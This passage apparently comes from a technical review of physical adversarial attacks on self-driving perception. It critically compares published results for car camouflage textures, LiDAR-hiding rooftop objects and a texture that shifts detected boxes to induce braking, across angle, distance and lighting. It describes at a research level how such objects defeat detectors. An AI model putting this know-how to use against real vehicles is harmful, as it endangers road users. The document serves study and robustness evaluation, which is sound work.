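The method triples the benefit for the harder view but slightly sets back the easier one. The two views still conflict, and the method favours whichever one the attack is currently weakest on. If view B becomes the harder one, it takes priority at a later step. This is closer to min-max optimisation than to ordinary averaging.

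Liang and colleagues tested each remedy separately. They designed the textures against YOLOv3, not Faster R-CNN. The table gives the detectors' average precision (AP) at an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.5, where lower figures mean a stronger attack.

| Detector | Neither remedy | Calibration only | Conflict removal only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 11.8% | 3.5% | 8.6% | 2.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | 41.0% | 18.3% | 31.6% | 14.6% |

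Calibration accounts for most of the improvement on both detectors, but this comparison doesn't show that it works by making near and distant views more consistent. The full method's figures match its results at 10 metres, so the comparison appears to cover many angles at a single distance. Calibration may help mainly by changing more of the texture at every step, whatever the distance. Separate results at 5 and 15 metres, with and without calibration, would show which explanation is right.

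The full method kept the detector's AP between 1.2% and 3.9% at every distance tested, from 5 to 15 metres. AP varied more with camera height, from 12.5% with the camera level with the car to zero at elevations of 15° and above. Liang and colleagues explain that tyres, which the texture doesn't cover, are visible from low angles and help the detector to recognise the car. The average over all elevations includes views from as high as 60°, so it overstates how well the method would work on roads, where cameras on other cars are nearly level. From 0° to 10°, the method's average AP was 5.8%, compared with 22.3% for RAUCA, the strongest earlier texture in the comparison.

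All six detectors in the study draw two-dimensional boxes on single images, and the real-world tests used printed textures on 1:24 scale models. The problems Liang and colleagues describe should also arise with 3D detectors, because any designer who renders one texture from many views must combine the gradients. The study did not test whether their remedies work as well for a multi-camera detector, which merges several views before it draws a box.

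### Using the change of view as the attack

The methods so far try to make an object's effect the same from every viewpoint. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead use the variation between viewpoints. They designed a texture attached to a vehicle so that, as another vehicle passes, the texture's changing appearance shifts the detected box a little further in each frame. The detector still finds the car, but the passing vehicle's driving software may treat the shifting box as a car moving into its lane, and brake.

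The experiments added textures to recorded nuScenes scenes, then ran three multi-camera detectors followed by tracking, prediction and planning software. In scenes not used for the design, the box moved by an average of 0.12, 0.29 and 0.52 metres in three successive frames. The simulated vehicle braked hard in 55% of cases with one planner and 62% with another.

The headline success rate of 87.5% is weak evidence of universality. It represents seven successes in a group of eight scenes involving vans, and Ju and colleagues designed and tested the texture on the same scenes. The effect also barely carried over to other detectors. A texture designed against one detector moved the box predicted by another by at most 0.13 metres in the final frame. All the results come from recorded data and simulation.

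Larger changes of viewing angle generally produced larger shifts. When Ju and colleagues stopped selecting scenes for a large change of angle, the final shift against the detector BEVDet fell from 0.68 to 0.48 metres. This reverses part of the 2017 argument that movement protects the vehicle because errors from one view disappear in the next. A majority vote or a tracker can discard errors that come and go, but these errors grow steadily in one direction, much like the movement of a real car changing lanes.

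## Results by angle, distance and lighting, in simulation and on real cars

Most success rates for adversarial objects are averages over whatever viewpoints a dataset contains. A few studies have instead placed the host car at chosen angles and distances, moved a sensor towards it, or tested an object outside the simulator.

### BEVCA at 24 positions

Lyu and colleagues tested BEVCA, their full-car texture, at six angles and four distances in the CARLA simulator. They made 40 samples for each of the 24 combinations, with backgrounds from several CARLA towns. The detector was the base version of BEVFormer, which they had also used to design the texture. The table gives the average precision (AP) for the textured car, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

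| Distance | 0° | 60° | 120° | 180° | 240° | 300° | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.278 | 0.005 | 0.206 | 0.123 | 0.242 | 0.088 | 0.157 |
| 15 m | 0.129 | 0.184 | 0.332 | 0.641 | 0.293 | 0.282 | 0.310 |
| 25 m | 0.468 | 0.311 | 0.167 | 0.404 | 0.300 | 0.347 | 0.333 |
| 40 m | 0.376 | 0.278 | 0.218 | 0.001 | 0.195 | 0.197 | 0.211 |
| Average | 0.313 | 0.195 | 0.231 | 0.292 | 0.258 | 0.228 | 0.253 |

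The overall average of 0.253 is fairly close to the 0.191 in the main test, but the individual cells range from 0.001 to 0.641. The only figure for ordinary paint is the average of 0.618 from the main test.

The angles appear to give the host car's position around the sensor vehicle, and so which camera faces it. They don't show which side of the texture that camera records, because that also depends on the host car's heading. If 0° means straight ahead, as is usual, the texture was weakest on average when the host car was directly in front, where missing a car matters most for braking.

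At 180° and 15 metres, the texture had no visible effect. Its AP of 0.641 is slightly higher than the average for ordinary paint, so this result doesn't support Lyu and colleagues' conclusion that the attack stays strong in every configuration tested. The texture may still have lowered the AP there. If ordinary paint scored 0.9, for example, 0.641 would be a drop of 29%, but the comparison can't be made without a result for ordinary paint at the same position.

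The low figures at 40 metres, by contrast, may overstate the texture's effect. Lyu and colleagues attribute the fall in AP between 25 and 40 metres to the detector's weaker performance at long range. The texture reduced average AP at 40 metres by 66% if the average for ordinary paint was still 0.618 at that distance, but by only 30% if it was 0.3. The 0.001 at 180° could come from a very effective texture or from a detector that hardly ever finds a car at that position.

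As distance increased from 10 to 25 metres, the average AP of the textured car rose from 0.157 to 0.333, even though detection normally gets harder with distance. The texture must therefore have become less effective, which fits Lyu and colleagues' explanation that the detector can no longer detect the finer parts of the pattern.

Some of the variation between cells may be noise. At 180°, AP goes from 0.123 to 0.641, then to 0.404 and 0.001. With 40 independent samples, a simple miss rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so chance alone would rarely produce such large jumps. But samples from the same few streets are not independent, and one difficult background could affect many of them. Repeating the grid with ordinary paint would take another 960 simulated samples and answer most of these questions.

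### AE-Morpher and the approaching sensor

Zhu and colleagues, who developed AE-Morpher, studied how moving the sensor affects adversarial LiDAR objects. They started with objects made largely by Tu and colleagues' 2020 method and found that a simulated sensor often recorded a point cloud quite different from the one the designer had intended.

They blame the irregular surface. The optimisation moves the corners of the mesh, but most laser beams land on the faces between them. If the depth of a surface changes by 20 centimetres over a height of 5 centimetres, a beam that lands 2 centimetres too high records a depth that is off by 8 centimetres. On a flat surface facing the sensor, the same error hardly changes the depth.

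AE-Morpher keeps only the points that contribute most to hiding the car and rebuilds the object from regular, flat surfaces around them, to reduce how much the recorded points change. Expectation over transformation instead looks for a shape that still works when those points change.

In the first test, the sensor and the host car stood still. Zhu and colleagues made 200 objects for each of two detectors, and every object hid a car at 15 metres in an initial digital check. They chose 15 metres because, by their figure, a car needs that distance to brake from 50 km/h. They then put the objects on the back of a car in SVL, a driving simulator, and counted how many still hid it.

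| Detector | Object | 10 m | 14 m | 15 m | 16 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | Original | 46.5% | 45.5% | 46.0% | 34.5% |
| PointPillars | Rebuilt | 51.5% | 65.0% | 84.0% | 41.0% |
| PointRCNN | Original | 38.5% | 55.0% | 58.0% | 44.5% |
| PointRCNN | Rebuilt | 41.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 50.5% |

More than half of the original objects that worked digitally against PointPillars failed in the simulator at the distance they were designed for. Rebuilding the objects helped a great deal at 15 metres, but only within a narrow range. With PointPillars, the share that worked fell from 84% at 15 metres to 41% at 16. Testing only at the design distance would have made the method look far more robust than it is.

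In the second test, Zhu and colleagues connected the simulator to Apollo 7.0, which uses PointPillars, and drove the sensor vehicle towards the host car. They recorded a frame about every 13 centimetres and stopped 2 metres away. The table gives the share of frames in which Apollo missed the car, averaged over five objects.

| Approach | Original objects | Rebuilt objects |
|---|---|---|
| Same lane, from 10 m | 59% | 98% |
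| Same lane, from 15 m | 66% | 88% |
| Same lane, from 20 m | 71% | 86% |
| Next lane, from 10 m | 61% | 85% |
| Next lane, from 15 m | 59% | 83% |
| Next lane, from 20 m | 61% | 85% |

The paper's headline figure of 91.1% is for the best of the five objects on the 20-metre approach in the same lane, where the average was 86%. The average improvement of 38.64% reported in the abstract applies to the approach from 10 metres. From 20 metres, the improvement was 15.7 percentage points. The introduction's claim of 100% success over 20 metres conflicts with the detailed results, in which only some approaches from 10 metres reached 100%.

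A comparison of the three starting distances suggests that nearly all the improvement from rebuilding the objects came in the last 10 metres. If the last 8 metres of the longest approach went like the approach from 10 metres, the rebuilt objects hid the car in roughly 75% of frames between 20 and 10 metres, compared with roughly 80% for the originals.

Size may be one reason the originals did so well farther away. Seen from behind, they covered 2.4 to 3.5 square metres, about as much as the rear of a car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high. The rebuilt objects covered only 0.7 to 1 square metre but did better overall, so their advantage can't come from blocking more of the car. The results for these approaches include neither a bare car nor a plain object of the same size, so they don't show how much of the 86% is due to having a large object on the back of the car.

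The success rate of the rebuilt objects still depended on their size, and it fell when Zhu and colleagues made the objects less tall. The least conspicuous one covered 17% of the car's rear view and hid the car from the detector in 81% of frames from directly behind and 69% from the next lane.

The range of angles was also limited. The adjacent-lane approaches began 10° to 19° off the host car's axis, and the angle grew as the vehicles drew closer. The rebuilt surface faces backwards and has its designed shape only on that side, so these results don't cover a vehicle coming from the front. Such an object could be universal for rear approaches but not for all viewpoints.

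### Four driving scenarios

Cheng and colleagues tested PointPillars against their objects in four driving scenarios simulated in CARLA. In the first, a car cuts into the sensor vehicle's lane. In the second, the sensor vehicle follows another car. The third adds an unexpected obstacle, and in the fourth the sensor vehicle has to overtake one car to keep following another. The team ran each scenario with and without random noise (standard deviation 0.2) to imitate different sensor conditions.

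The table gives AP at an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.7. The last column is for an object optimised with the raw-score loss, one of the two 2025 losses.

| Scenario | No object | Plain sphere | 2020 method | 2025 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting in | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Following | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Following, with obstacle | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Overtaking | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
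| Cutting in, noisy | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Following, noisy | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Following, with obstacle, noisy | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Overtaking, noisy | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.21 |

The 2025 object beat the sphere in every scenario, with and without noise. The object made with the 2020 method did little better than the sphere, and no better when the sensor vehicle followed a car with an obstacle in the way.

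Noise greatly increased the effect of the control sphere. Without noise, the sphere lowered the average AP over the four scenarios from 0.585 to 0.505, about a third of the fall caused by the 2025 object. With noise, it lowered the average from 0.66 to 0.36, about two thirds of the fall. Testing the optimised object in noisy scans and the sphere in clean ones would therefore greatly overstate the effect of optimisation.

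Surprisingly, noise improved detection of bare cars in three of the four scenarios. PointPillars was trained on real scans, which always contain some noise, so the noisy simulation may have been closer to its training data. If so, the noisy rows may better reflect real driving.

### Printed objects and wrapped cars

Real-world tests are fewer and smaller. The next table gives the scale of each one.

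| Study | Set-up | Samples | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, 2019 | Full-size printed object on the road | 36 frames, and 18 for the control | Box of the same size | Missed in all 36 frames; box missed in 6 of 18 |
| Zhu and colleagues, night | Cardboard object on a car's roof | Not stated | Plain cardboard | Car missed in 71.4%; always found with plain cardboard |
| Zhu and colleagues, day | Cardboard object on another car's boot lid | Not stated | None reported | Car missed in 80.8% |
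| Cheng and colleagues | Printed object on a small car | Not stated | None reported | Illustration without a success rate |
| Lyu and colleagues | Printed texture on a full-size Audi | 150 for each finish | Ordinary paint and the 2D texture CNCA | 42% to 64%, depending on the detector |

Cao and colleagues drove a car with a 64-line LiDAR past their object and later ran the recorded scans through the perception software of Apollo 2.0. The box is a useful control because it shows that Apollo missed an ordinary object of that size a third of the time. The 67-percentage-point difference is large, but successive frames from one drive are nearly identical, so 36 frames are much weaker evidence than 36 separate trials. The test also involved no host car.

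Before printing an object, the group also tested orientation in simulation. An object optimised for several angles at once went undetected by Apollo at all five angles listed in the results, from −10° to 10°. This range is wide enough to cover careless placement, but it is a small part of the range that passing traffic encounters.

Zhu and colleagues tested host cars. In the night test, they moved a 16-line LiDAR slowly towards a Toyota from about 12 metres away and ran PointPillars on the recorded scans. They call this a 12-metre range, but they describe the sensor stopping 3 metres from the car in the daytime test, so the night test probably covered about 9 metres.

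The night test has the best control of the real-car rooftop experiments covered here. Plain cardboard on the same roof never made the detector miss the car, so the effect came from the object's shape, not the cardboard itself. The description doesn't give the size of the plain piece, and a piece smaller than the adversarial object would have been a weaker control. The test covers one car, one place and one direction of approach.

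Both real-world rates were lower than the best simulated ones. Zhu and colleagues suggest three reasons. They could attach an object wherever it worked best in the simulator, but gravity and weak adhesive limited their choice of position outdoors. A real scan contained about 450,000 points, compared with 7,000 in the simulator, and real people and cars moved through the scene. The real sensor also had 16 laser lines instead of 64.

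Cheng and colleagues present their printed object as evidence that attacks transfer from simulation to a physical LiDAR. Their illustration includes no count or control, so it can show only that this happened at least once. They left real-world testing out of their formal protocol because such tests are expensive, complex and hard to standardise.

### The full-size Audi

Lyu and colleagues' test is the largest of the five. They built a platform with six cameras arranged as they are on a nuScenes vehicle, and recorded the Audi at various angles and distances in each of three finishes. For the cars that each detector found in ordinary paint, the table gives the share it missed when the finish changed, at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

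| Detector | CNCA | BEVCA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer base | 30.0% | 49.6% | 19.6 points |
| BEVFormer small | 29.5% | 47.0% | 17.5 points |
| BEVDet | 42.8% | 64.4% | 21.6 points |
| BEVDet, CBGS version | 35.0% | 42.1% | 7.1 points |

BEVCA appeared to transfer very well, averaging 51% on the three detectors not used to design it, slightly more than on BEVFormer, the model it was designed against. But CNCA, which was optimised against 2D detectors, averaged 36% on the same three, 15 points less than BEVCA.

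CNCA did surprisingly well on the real car. It hid the car from the base BEVFormer in 30% of samples, though in simulation it lowered the same detector's AP by only 8%. The two tests used different measures, and each finish was recorded separately, which may explain part of the gap. Any boldly patterned wrap might also confuse detectors trained mostly on plain cars, but the test did not include a random pattern to check this.

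The detectors still found other cars, scooters and pedestrians in the published examples, so the texture seems to have hidden the Audi without disabling detection across the whole scene.

Angles and distances varied during the recording, but the results combine them into one rate for each detector. It remains unknown whether the texture has no visible effect on the real car at some positions, as happened in simulation at 180° and 15 metres.

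### How much of a driving system the tests included

A detector is only one part of the software that drives a vehicle. Apollo 2.0, which Cao and colleagues tested, uses a map to discard points away from the road before the network runs. Apollo then groups the network's cells into obstacles and tracks them over several frames. Cao and colleagues designed their objects for single frames, but they ran the recordings from the drive through Apollo's perception software.

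Zhu and colleagues attacked Apollo's camera and LiDAR detectors together in simulation. They coloured a rebuilt object to fool SMOKE, the default camera detector in Apollo 7.0, while its shape fooled PointPillars, the LiDAR detector. As the sensor approached from 20 metres, the combined system missed the car in 75.6% of frames. They don't report a control with ordinary colours, so the contribution of each sensor is unclear.

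These tests count the frames in which a detector missed its target, not how often a car failed to brake. In the real-world tests, Cao, Zhu, Lyu and their colleagues ran the detectors on previously recorded sensor data, so no vehicle acted on the results. The 2021 simulation in which an Apollo vehicle hit a traffic cone in all 100 runs did test whether a missed detection led to a collision, but the cone hid only itself, not another object.

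Zhu and colleagues mention Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise as reasons to care about such attacks, and Lyu and colleagues also mention Tesla. Neither group tested a commercial driving system. The open-source system Apollo is the closest to a commercial one in these experiments because, according to Cao and colleagues, it is in active industrial use.

### Textures in changing light

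The same paint produces different pixels at noon, at dusk and in fog, because a camera records reflected light. Abdelfattah and colleagues lit their coloured rooftop object with a single simulated sun, 45° above the scene. The KITTI photographs were taken in varying sunlight, so the object's shading didn't always match its surroundings. With only one sun position, the results also can't show how well the object would work at other times of day. This limitation matters most for the EPNet attack, where colour alone hid almost half the cars.

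Studies of full-car textures have varied the light much more, but mainly with detectors that draw two-dimensional boxes. *R-PGA* (2026) tested several textures on a 1:24 model car, using about 1,200 photographs of each under strong, normal and low light. The table gives the YOLOv3 detector's AP at an IoU of 0.5 for the unaltered car and four of the textures.

| Texture | Strong light | Normal light | Low light |
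|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.909 | 0.913 | 0.917 |
| DTA | 0.787 | 0.804 | 0.907 |
| GCAC | 0.635 | 0.235 | 0.815 |
| ACTIVE | 0.347 | 0.243 | 0.396 |
| R-PGA | 0.303 | 0.185 | 0.364 |

Unlike BEVCA's grid, this test has a separate baseline for each condition. AP for the unaltered car hardly changed across conditions, so the changes in the other rows come from the textures. All four textures worked less well in low light, but the size of the difference varied widely. GCAC lowered AP by 74% in normal light but by only 11% in low light, while R-PGA lowered it by 80% and 60%. GCAC would have ranked close to the best textures in a comparison made only in normal light.

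The viewpoints were less realistic than the lighting. The camera was 20 to 50 centimetres from the model car, equivalent to 5 to 12 metres from a full-size car, and pointed down at 30° and 60°, much more steeply than a camera on another car would.

Liang and colleagues tested their texture at noon, sunset and night and in fog and rain, also using YOLOv3. They report that fog and rain can weaken an attack by obscuring important parts of the pattern, but that their texture held up better than earlier ones in all conditions. Liu and colleagues used four lighting conditions in CARLA, with sunny and overcast skies, each at noon and at dawn or dusk. Their main charts group the results by angle and detector, not by lighting.

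*ALLUDE* (2026) tests a simulated Audi E-Tron in nine weather conditions along the same frontal camera path, and along five camera paths at clear noon. One combination belongs to both sets, so there are 13 in total. The experiments allow a comparison between weather and camera movement, with ordinary paint and a random pattern as controls.

Changing the camera path weakened the textures more than changing the weather did. The texture RAUCA reduced the AP of DETR, another 2D detector, to zero on average across the weather conditions, but only to 0.46 across the camera paths. A texture optimised with ALLUDE's own system reduced AP to zero in all nine weather conditions, but it also weakened substantially when the camera moved along other paths. Older textures depended more on the weather. FCA failed completely at clear noon and almost completely in light rain, while CAMOU failed at clear noon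 and in all three kinds of fog.

Tests on the frontal path may understate the effect of weather. A strong texture seen from a favourable angle can lose some of its effect and still work. Fog could matter more from an angle where the texture barely works, but the 13 combinations don't include fog with a side view.

None of these results transfer directly to a 3D detector. A multi-camera detector such as BEVFormer estimates the car's distance from the images and also uses earlier frames, so changing light could affect it differently. Lyu and colleagues did use 3D detectors in their outdoor test. They name lighting as one of the gaps between simulation and reality but leave measuring it to future work.

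### Daylight and reflectivity for LiDAR

A LiDAR emits its own light, so the position of a recorded point depends on where the surface is and hardly at all on its colour or the height of the sun. Zhu and colleagues argue that lighting, glare, weather and printing errors weaken camera attacks, whereas LiDAR attacks lose strength mainly because of the gaps between laser beams.

The two outdoor tests by Zhu and colleagues fit this view, since the objects worked both at night and by day. The tests don't isolate the effect of daylight, because the daytime test also used a different car, a different mounting position and an object with taller layers. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the taller layers may explain the higher daytime success rate. Rain and fog differ from daylight because droplets can reflect or weaken the pulses.

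A LiDAR does record the surface's reflectivity. In KITTI and nuScenes, each point has three numbers for its position and a fourth for reflectivity, and many detectors learn from all four. Apollo 2.0 describes each cell of its grid with eight numbers. Two concern reflectivity, one giving the average for the cell and the other the value for its highest point. The highest point in a cell over the roof would usually lie on a rooftop object, so the object's material would determine the second number.

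The rooftop tests by Tu and Cheng and their colleagues excluded reflectivity. Cheng and colleagues note that different LiDAR sensors give very different reflectivity values, so detectors trained on different datasets may learn different patterns. Excluding reflectivity makes experiments easier to compare but omits information that a real detector may use.

The omission could bias the results in either direction. A detector that has learned how car paint reflects laser light might discount points from cardboard or plastic, which would weaken the attack. It might also become less confident because the car's roof looks unfamiliar, which would strengthen the attack for reasons unrelated to the optimised shape. A control object made of the same material separates the effect of the material from that of the shape. Zhu and colleagues included one in their night test, and the detector still found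 the car under plain cardboard, so reflectivity alone can't explain why it missed the car under the shaped piece.
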